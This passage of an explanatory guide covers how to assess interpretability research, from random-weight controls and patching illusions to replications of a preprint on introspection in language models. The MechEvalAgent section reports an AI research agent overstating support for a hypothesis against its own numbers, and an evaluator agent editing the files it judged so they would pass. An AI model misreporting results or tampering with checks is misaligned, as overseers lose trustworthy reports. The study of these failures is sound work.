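Training can still change a "partly random" direction a good deal, though. In the most permissive version, each direction started at random and training could turn it by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 1 means identical. After a turn of 37 degrees, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was unrelated to at the start. The table therefore shows that the standard scores hardly change when researchers restrict what the autoencoder can learn, which is still a problem for a paper that relies on those scores.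 It doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9%, although they reproduced the activations fairly well (71% of the variance). The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. The choice of design therefore matters a lot, but Heap and colleagues mostly used TopK, and their scores still did not separate trained networks from random ones.

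### Probes and the dead salmon

Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations in a random version of BERT, described earlier, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also has cases that this correction doesn't remove. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using the activations of the real BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. This is presumably because a random network's activations still carry information about whether a review contains words such as "awful".

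Another test repeated part of a well-known study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had trained probes to read the location of places from a model's activations. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the word vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the vectors had passed through layers with random weights, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last few layers. The model had learned some geography, but much of it was in its word vectors. A paper that compared the probe only with guessing would attribute all of it to the layers.

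This control takes little compute because the random copies need no training and only a few are needed. If the real network beats all $B$ copies, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

Some researchers would rather fix the methods than add statistical tests. *Dead Salmons* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. It also exempts exploratory work, which seems right. A feature found without controls can still be a good hypothesis, as long as the abstract doesn't present it as a finding.

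### Explanations that fit equally well

A method can also pass every test on random networks and still give only one of many explanations that fit. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One team switches off B, sees that the output is still always right, and reports that the network computes its output through A. Another team switches off A and reports that the network computes its output through B. Anyone who reruns either experiment can confirm its result.

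To settle the matter, someone has to run an intervention that neither team tried. If they set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the team that credits only B would have predicted 0. The same test on B contradicts the other team's explanation, so only the explanation with both units fits both results.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers counted the explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 ("exclusive or"). They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

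There are many ways to build "exclusive or" from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or look for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two such recipes and searching the network for places where each might run. Both recipes passed the standard intervention test perfectly, in a combined 159 places.

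As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different explanations. The two recipes are stronger evidence, since they describe different algorithms. The networks are tiny compared with a language model. In a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits, but nobody can count all the working circuits in a large model. Mahale found that most pairs of usable circuits in GPT-2 Small led to different statements about the model, which suggests the problem persists in language models.

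When more than one circuit works, a rerun with the same search and settings will find the same circuit and seem to confirm that it is the only mechanism. A reimplementation with other settings may find a different circuit, and its authors may report a failure to replicate.

An explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. But in the example with A and B, the first team's explanation doesn't provide that control. Someone who believed it and wanted to stop the network from ever outputting 1 would remove A, and nothing would change. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

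### An intervention that works by another route

A 2023 result showed how a successful intervention can mislead researchers about which part of a model produces a behavior. The result concerns *patching*, in which researchers run a model on one input and replace some of its activations with those from another input. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction.

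*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) begins with a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit isn't connected to the output and the second is always zero, so only the third determines the output.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if the patch had replaced the stored input, but the third unit, where the network actually stores it, still holds 1. The patch used the difference between the two inputs in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second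 unit, which never varies in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task with Mary and John. To choose the right name, the model uses information about which name came first. The researchers used an optimization program to search for directions that would push the model towards the wrong name when patched. It searched both an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

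| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the program found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later steps don't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects, as they should if the direction carries the information. In the MLP layer, removing a part that can't influence the output by itself eliminates most of the effect, and replacing the whole layer's activations slightly improves the model's performance. The direction there works only because the patch creates a route that the model doesn't normally use.

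Rerunning the experiment or trying new prompts would not reveal this error. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names, objects and sentence templates that the search hadn't used, and the effect was still there. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search program, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argued that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the model.

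The first objection has some merit. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels are arbitrary in the three-unit network, because the same network can be described in rotated coordinates that make the "illusory" direction the real one. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. Later work has mostly added to the worry. *Dead Salmons* cites a 2025 study in which Sutter and colleagues found that the broader family of methods that includes this search can produce explanations for random networks.

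Both sides could accept that patching this direction changes the answer. The numbers in the table count against the stronger claim that the MLP layer stores the information. The same distinction applies to editing facts. Makelov and colleagues made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by patching a direction in layers where replacing all the activations had almost no effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

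### Results from one model, stated of models in general

A finding can be free of all these problems and still be true of only one network. Replications often don't test whether it holds for others, because researchers tend to use the same few open models. Makelov, Mahale and Goodfire all worked on GPT-2 Small, and Heap and colleagues chose Pythia partly because so many others use it. Ten studies of GPT-2 Small can get the same result and still provide very little evidence about Claude.

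In most sciences, researchers study a sample and draw conclusions about a population. Trott points out that interpretability research has no agreed population and no idea of what a representative sample of language models would be. It isn't even obvious what it means for two models to have the same component. It could mean that the components do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to the same kinds of parts, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. A paper may have evidence for one of these and leave readers to assume the others.

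In Trott's own experiment, the heads that attend to the preceding token matched across models more closely in timing than in position. The larger Pythia models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads went on to direct more attention to that token. This was close to the easiest possible test, since the models had the same training data and basic design. Trott measured only where the heads direct attention, which doesn't prove what function they serve in the model.

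The random-weights control has the same limitation. Explanation scores distinguished trained from random networks in one-layer models, and to some extent in the smallest Pythia model, but hardly at all in the largest. Anyone who checked the scores only on small networks would have concluded that they were sound.

It is sometimes reasonable to generalize from one model. Trott cites induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths. He suggests this is because they directly help predict text, and because researchers define them in terms of tokens rather than human concepts. If he is right, a claim about how models copy a repeated phrase should be more likely to hold in new models than a claim about how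 they represent deception.

### What running the code can catch

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could find such problems by running a study's code as well as reading the report. The agent, MechEvalAgent, uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. The paper tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. An AI research agent produced 20 of them, ten by replicating published work and ten by pursuing open questions. The other ten were human researchers' code repositories.

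More than 90% had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence. Those rates sound worse than they are, because the system ran each check three times and counted a failure if any run failed, and because the failures included missing software packages and code that repeated the same block instead of using a function.

In one of the more serious cases, the research agent was replicating the best-known study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The circuit the agent found should have kept most of the full model's preference for the right name when run on its own, but it kept −4.2%, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result from its training data. If so, this is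 a shared error that human replicators are less prone to, and a reason to look at the numbers in AI-run replications of famous papers before the conclusion.

In another case, the research agent reported a circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions. It had run the right control, but the result contradicted its claim, because removing the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random components.

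Three human experts who helped write the study assessed the same 30 pieces of research, with one expert for each piece. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. Its judgments matched the experts' more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it couldn't run the code. It usually took under half an hour for the agent-written studies and about an hour for the human ones, while the experts spent 2.2 hours on average.

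Humans found 20 problems that the evaluator missed, which shows why it helps to have both. In one study of multilingual prompts, for example, the research agent presented a score from a single translation task as the average for the whole task. The evaluator also needed watching, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was judging so that they would pass.

Running the code is a good way to find a conclusion that contradicts the paper's own numbers. It is less useful against the other errors in this section, because an explanation score from a random network or a patch through an unused route gives the same result every time. Catching those errors requires a different experiment. Some automated systems now attempt this. For example, the verification step in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retests conclusions with other methods, datasets and models.

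### Controls to look for

Few preprints include every useful control, and those missing from the main text may be in an appendix or in a citing paper that uses the same method. The most important controls are random weights and a simpler baseline for a probe or an autoencoder, and random directions and a second method for steering and patching.

- *Random weights.* The authors run the same analysis on at least 20 copies of the network with random weights, and the trained network beats them all. If the claim is about what the layers compute, the copies should keep the trained word vectors.
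- *Random directions.* A random vector of the same length has much less effect than the steering vector. For a circuit, the comparison is with random components of the same number and kind.
- *A simpler baseline.* A probe on the word vectors alone, or a count of the words in the text, does clearly worse than the probe in the paper.
- *Held-out prompts.* The effect appears on prompts that the authors didn't use to choose the layer, direction or threshold. New sentence templates are a better test than new names in the old templates.
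- *A second model family.* A result in Pythia also appears in Llama or Qwen. Another size of Pythia has the same training data and much the same design, so it is a weaker test.
- *A second method.* The second method should be able to fail where the first succeeds. After patching one direction in a layer, for example, the authors could patch the whole layer, which is how Makelov and colleagues caught the MLP direction.

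## A worked example: a preprint on introspection in language models

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, is a good preprint for trying every check. By December 2026, more than a dozen works had tested its main experiment, explained the result another way or cited the preprint in passing.

### What the preprint claims

The weakest claim is that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named an added concept in about 20% of trials. In the abstract, Lindsey claims more broadly that current language models have some "functional introspective awareness". (The web version has "functional awareness" there, so anyone quoting it should specify the version.) He suggests that the model may have some way of detecting unusual activations, but doesn't claim to have found a mechanism. Whether any of this amounts to introspection depends on the definition.

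To make the vectors, Lindsey drew 50 words at random. For each one, he asked the model to talk about the word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In the test prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector to the model's activations starting just before that question and continuing to the end of the answer.

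Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted only if the tested model was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported noticing something *before* mentioning the concept. The last requirement matters because a steered model tends to mention its concept eventually, and could then infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

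When a model succeeds, its saying yes is more interesting than its naming the concept. A model steered with a "bread" vector will naturally say "bread", but nothing about bread suggests that somebody has tampered with the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* credits this argument to Morris and Plunkett, who considered detection the best test so far of whether a report depends on the internal state it describes.

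In 100 trials where Lindsey added no vector, the production models never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 3%. The 20% figure is less precise. If he tried each of the 50 words once, a true rate anywhere between 11% and 33% could have produced it by chance. He also chose the best layer and strength after comparing several, but he then used the same settings on new lists of words, and the model had some successes in every category, so the effect doesn't come only from a lucky choice of layer.

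Several of his controls address more ordinary explanations:

- The vectors might make the model say yes to anything. Lindsey added them while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the model didn't say yes more often.
- Saying yes might simply be the easiest way to bring up the concept. He changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept it liked, and the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.
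- Any disturbance might do. Random vectors worked less well. Even at a larger size, they succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials.

Another result fits the claim less well. Reversed concept vectors have no obvious meaning, but at a suitable strength they worked about as well as the originals, and the words the model then named showed no pattern. So the model can report a thought even when there isn't a particular one.

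Lindsey acknowledges most of the limits. He writes that failure is still the norm, that the mechanism could be shallow and narrow, that he used only a few prompts, and that the model may have made up the rest of what it said about its experience. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, adding a vector raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of those 50 answers suggested introspection.

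In another of the preprint's experiments, Lindsey inserted a random word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but apologized less often if he had added that word's vector to its earlier activations. The replications below all concern the injected-thought experiment, so they don't test this result.

### One author, one employer and closed models

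Having a single author is reason to take off a few points at most. The acknowledgements name 26 people. Three colleagues suggested control experiments, the philosopher David Chalmers commented on a draft, and Derek Shiller inspired a control that Lindsey added in a revision. The paper therefore received far more scrutiny than a single name suggests, though Lindsey doesn't credit any of them with rerunning the experiment.

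Lindsey works for the company that sells the models, so a reader should check whether the paper reports unfavorable results. It does report them, including the 80% failure rate and the reversed vectors.

The models being closed matters more than either of these facts. Success in open models makes the general claim more likely, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the 20% figure.

### The first tests, from December 2025 to February 2026

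Theia Vogel's December post, "Small models can introspect, too", reported that adding a vector made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B more likely to answer yes, and that the size of the shift depended largely on the prompt's wording. Victor Godet worried that the vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, and found a similar shift in Mistral-22B when he asked whether 1+1=3.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) explains this check. Researchers add the same vector when they ask the model about injected thoughts and when they ask an unrelated question, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. If both answers move towards yes by the same amount, the model just leans towards yes. If only the first answer moves, a general lean towards yes doesn't explain the change. Mistral's answers moved together, so Godet's later success with a task that didn't require a yes or no answer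 is the stronger evidence of detection.

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) ran Lindsey's prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and reported a success rate of 20%, "exactly matching" his. The match is a coincidence, since their 20% comes from the best combination of layer, strength and vector type, and the rate over all combinations was 3.3%. They also used a different model to grade the answers, and they don't mention Lindsey's rule that the model must report a detection before it names the concept when they describe the grading.

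The effect also nearly vanished when they changed the question. The model's accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance when they asked whether they had injected a given concept (60%) or which of two concepts they had injected (56%). When they injected two concepts at once, the model's answers never included both.

The researchers found one ability that seemed more reliable. When asked whether an injection was weak, moderate, strong or very strong, the model was right up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But that score comes from trials at a single strength, 9, where the right answer is always "moderate". A model that tended to say "moderate" would score well on those trials without detecting the strength. Across all settings, the model was right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing, though incoherent answers counted as wrong. *A mechanistic study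 of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a more robust result from the same group. The yes-or-no answers partly reflect a general shift towards yes, but a harder test with ten sentences still shows an effect after accounting for that shift.

In February, Vogel, writing as Theia Pearson-Vogel, and three colleagues published *Latent Introspection*. It expands on her post with the same Qwen model, so the two count as one replication. The design is stricter than Lindsey's. The team added the vector only while the model processed the first part of the conversation, and removed it before asking the question. The model had therefore written nothing under the vector's influence from which it could infer the answer, and could rely only on traces left in its stored computations.

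With a plain prompt, adding a vector raised the probability that the model gave to "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% without a vector to 39.9% with one. The same vectors hardly changed the model's answers to questions with an obvious yes or no answer.

Other prompts in the study make it doubtful that the model has the ability and just needs the right explanation to use it. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and padded the prompt with meaningless filler. A model could answer that question just because the concept is active, without detecting the interference. The model also did about as well when the researchers falsely said they had retrained its weights as when they told it the truth.

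*Latent Introspection* also estimates the answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. With the vector and a suitable prompt, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. If Claude models do something similar, counting their final answers would underestimate how often they detect a vector.

### Detecting something without knowing what

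In March, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald of the University of Texas at Austin published *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the largest of the replications. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts, using code that built on an open replication by Neev Parikh. Lederman had commented on a draft of Lindsey's preprint, and both thank Lindsey for discussions. The two groups know each other, but they don't share authors or an employer.

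At the best layer, Qwen's answers reported an injection in 54% of trials with a vector and Llama's in 32%, and neither model's answers did so in any control trial. Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so a false positive rate of several percent is possible. The rates exclude incoherent answers, and Lederman and Mahowald kept only injection strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer.

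The effect appeared in Llama 3.1 405B at strengths of 7 to 10 and in Qwen at 3.5 to 6. Someone who tested Llama at the strengths that suit Qwen would probably have reported that the effect doesn't replicate in that model. Any report of a failed replication in Llama should therefore list the strengths tested.

Naming was much less accurate than detection, with at most 14% correct at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the vector, whereas a model with partial access to the concept would probably guess something related, such as "ocean" for "river". Lindsey's preprint hinted at this in a footnote, which reports that one variant of Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" and "elephant" when there was nothing to detect.

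Lederman and Mahowald then separated the two abilities by adding the vector only up to the end of the prompt, so that the model wrote its answer without it. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses also appeared earlier, around the 12th word of an answer, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The model seems to first report that something is there, then name the concept once steering has pushed its text towards it.

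They also checked for a bias towards yes that depends on the prompt. At many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when they asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At the other layers, it still said in 29% of trials at one setting that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Those rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so some detection remains after allowing for this bias, but less than the headline numbers suggest.

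### Lindsey's own follow-up

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also from March 2026, has six authors, including Lindsey as an adviser. Uzay Macar and colleagues worked mainly on Gemma3-27B and again found moderate detection with no false positives under the original prompt. The paper adds evidence about other models and about the mechanism, but it is hardly an independent check on Lindsey's judgement.

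Their most useful evidence against a simple bias towards answering yes comes from pairs of concepts. They subtracted one concept's vector from the other's and tested the model with the difference added, then with its opposite added instead. If detection depended on a single "say yes" direction, at most one of these two vectors could trigger it. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both vectors triggered detection 23% of the time.

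Macar and colleagues trace detection to two stages. Many features respond weakly to different disturbances, and together they switch off a smaller set of "gate" features that normally push the model towards answering "no". When the researchers restored the gate features to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The version of Gemma from before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, answered "yes" in about 40% of trials with or without a vector. So a "yes" is apparently evidence of detection only once the model has learned to answer "no" by default. Lindsey had likewise found that base models couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial.

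They also removed a direction in the activations that drives refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false positives occurred in 7.3% of control trials. Post-training may therefore teach models to deny having inner states even when they carry some signal of a disturbance.

### Tampering, or anything unusual?

In May, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepted that detection happens and asked what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, altering the activations always also puts the model in an unusual state, so success can't show whether the model is responding to the alteration or to the unusual state. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they leave the activations alone but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a certain concept.

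Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed Lindsey's original test, but often reported injections in the new trials too. This alone is only weak evidence against introspection, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened, which was also wrong. The researchers got stronger evidence when they added "manipulated text" as a third answer. Llama chose the right explanation about as often as it would have by chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed.

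Their result undermines the idea that a model that says yes has noticed tampering in particular. *Latent Introspection* supports them, since it found that a false story about retraining worked as well as the true one. Their conclusion is suitably narrow, as they don't say that the models can't introspect, and they concede in a footnote that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them.

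They also report that Qwen2.5-72B almost never claimed an injection. This apparent failure to replicate appears to be due to the prompt. *Latent Introspection* tested the same model and found 55% accuracy with no added document, where guessing gives 50%, but 79% to 94% when any of its five documents was added to the prompt.

A more dismissive account, which needs neither introspection nor anomaly detection, is that adding a vector makes the model less certain of everything. This would pull a nearly automatic "no" towards "yes", and the concept would then leak into the rest of the answer. Leakage explains a lot, since correct names come late and depend on continued steering. The claim about uncertainty fits the evidence less well. In *Latent Introspection*, responses to questions with well-known answers barely shifted, though responses to questions that the model often gets wrong shifted by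 up to 26 percentage points, sometimes more than responses to the introspection question. Lederman and Mahowald found that on plain questions whose answer is no, adding a vector made "yes" *less* likely relative to "no".

Random vectors are an imperfect control. Researchers usually match them to the concept vector in length, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts.

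### A test with ten possible answers

The best evidence against the uncertainty explanation came in September from Zou and colleagues, a group from four universities that shares no authors with the earlier papers. They replaced the yes-or-no question with a search task. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers add a vector at one of them, or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Greater uncertainty alone wouldn't explain why a model picks the right word out of ten. Because the researchers score only the first token of the answer, they need no AI judge, and the model can't use clues from its own text.

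Gemma-3-12B found the right position in 66% of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44%, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. A random choice among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance.

The study has two weaknesses. Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in a separate trial run, so the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary concepts. The models also sometimes named a position when there was no vector. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama did this in 26 of the 30 prompts without a vector. Neither weakness explains why the models so often picked the correct position.

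The mechanism is less settled than the behaviour. Zou and colleagues found that a set of 32 attention heads, about 3% to 4% of those in each model, influenced whether the model reported anything, and that one or two heads in a later layer helped to select the position. Macar and colleagues had found that no single head made a noticeable difference and that MLP layers accounted for most of the effect. Both groups describe two stages but attribute them to different components. They studied different models and tasks, so both could be right about the ones they studied.

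### Later papers that test something else

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) doesn't inject concepts, though its title makes it sound like another replication. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products according to hidden preferences, then asked it to state those preferences. Early in training, the model chose well but its reports hardly matched its choices (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation later reached 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. This is interesting evidence about knowledge of learned preferences, but that is a different ability, so it shouldn't change a reader's view of injected thoughts much.

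*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Lindsey's experiment but does not test its findings. It describes the experiment in three sentences and calls the evidence mixed on whether models have special access to their own states.

In November, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applied concept injection to a model that reads images, and scored separately whether the model detects an injection, names the concept, or claims to see it in the picture. It also warns against comparing layers by nominal injection strength alone. In Gemma-3-27B, concept vectors grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so the same nominal strength can change the model's activations by very different amounts.

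### The evidence in one table

The table lists works by how much they would change a reader's mind, from most to least. Among works that test the same thing, the more independent ones come first.

| Work | What it does with the claim | What differs from Lindsey's study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Introspect?*, May 2026 | Explains the result another way | People, models, added condition | Models detect vectors but can't tell them from a manipulative prompt |
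| *Content-Agnostic*, March 2026 | Tests it on other models and limits it | People, code, models, extra controls | Detection up to 54%, correct naming up to 14% |
| Zou and colleagues, September 2026 | Tests it on other models | People, code, models, task | 44% to 66% find the right position out of ten |
| Vogel's post and *Latent Introspection*, December 2025 and February 2026 | Tests it on other models | People, code, models, timing of the vector | From 0.3% to 39.9% "yes", depending on the prompt |
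| Godet's posts, 2025 | Explains it another way, then tests it | People, model, second task | A lean towards yes, but above chance without yes or no |
| Hahami and colleagues, December 2025 | Tests it on another model | People, code, model | 20% at the best setting, 3.3% overall |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, March 2026 | Tests it on other models and looks for the mechanism | Models, but Lindsey is a co-author | Detection with no false positives, and a two-stage circuit |
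| Atkinson and colleagues, October 2026 | Tests a different claim | People, models, method | Reports of learned preferences can become accurate |
| *Agentic Large Language Models*, October 2026 | Mentions it | No experiment | Calls the wider evidence mixed |

### How likely each version is now

This example assesses the claim that some language models report an injection more often when there is one, and that a general tendency to answer yes doesn't fully explain the difference. Suppose a reader gave this claim a probability of 0.30 before seeing any data. The probabilities below are rough judgements.

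| Evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's result and controls | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, much the same method | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| Zou and colleagues, a different task | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

The September study raises the probability most because a bias towards answering yes couldn't have produced its result. The other replications would raise it a little more, but all of these groups extract their vectors in similar ways, so it seems wise to stop at about 0.95.

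The remaining versions need separate numbers, and these are looser.

| Version of the claim | Status | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some models detect injected vectors | Well supported | 0.95 |
| Opus 4.1 detects and names them in something like 10% to 35% of trials | Only Anthropic can check | 0.85 |
| Injection works by releasing a default "no" in most models that show the effect | Partly tested | 0.5 |
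| More capable models do it better | Weakly supported | 0.4 |
| Detection itself tells the model which concept is present | Narrower than first stated | 0.2 |
| Models can tell tampering from other oddities without special training | Narrower than first stated | 0.1 |
| The same ability lets models report on their ordinary states | Untested | 0.3 |
| The model represents its own state as a state, and reports from that | Untested | 0.2 |

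The figure for Opus 4.1 is high because false positives were very rare and open models behave similarly. It is no higher because one company ran the only experiment on that model, using an AI judge and a layer it chose.

The link between introspection and capability rests mostly on Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best among the Claude models. Lindsey found no strong trend among the others, and small open models have since shown the effect. Differences in post-training could explain the Opus models' better results equally well.

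"Which concept" gets 0.2 rather than less because *Latent Introspection* recovered a good deal of information about the injected concept from the model's answers to a numbered list. In one condition, the model picked "programming" almost every time that was the correct answer, though it never picked "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this may only show that traces of the vector persist.

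The last two rows are little better than guesses. All the studies in this literature inject an artificial signal, and none has shown that the mechanism that detects it also reports on other things, such as the model's real reasons for an answer. For the final row, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel call for an experiment in which a system that monitors its own states would give different reports from one that merely reacts to them, along with evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the network. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can already count as introspection under Lindsey's definition.

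### What the counts would have said

A reader who distrusts striking papers with one author would have dismissed this one in October 2025 and been wrong about detection. The same reader might have been reassured in March by a follow-up with six authors, although it is the only replication in the table that shares an author with the original. Lederman and Mahowald's paper is a better check, even though it has only two authors.

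A reader who took citations for agreement would have made the opposite mistake. The count would have kept rising through 2026, and the reader would have accepted the strongest reading of the abstract just as the evidence increasingly supported a narrower one. A citation count treats the survey, which has three sentences on the preprint, the same as the paper by Lederman and Mahowald, who planned nearly 88,000 injection trials for each of their first two experiments.
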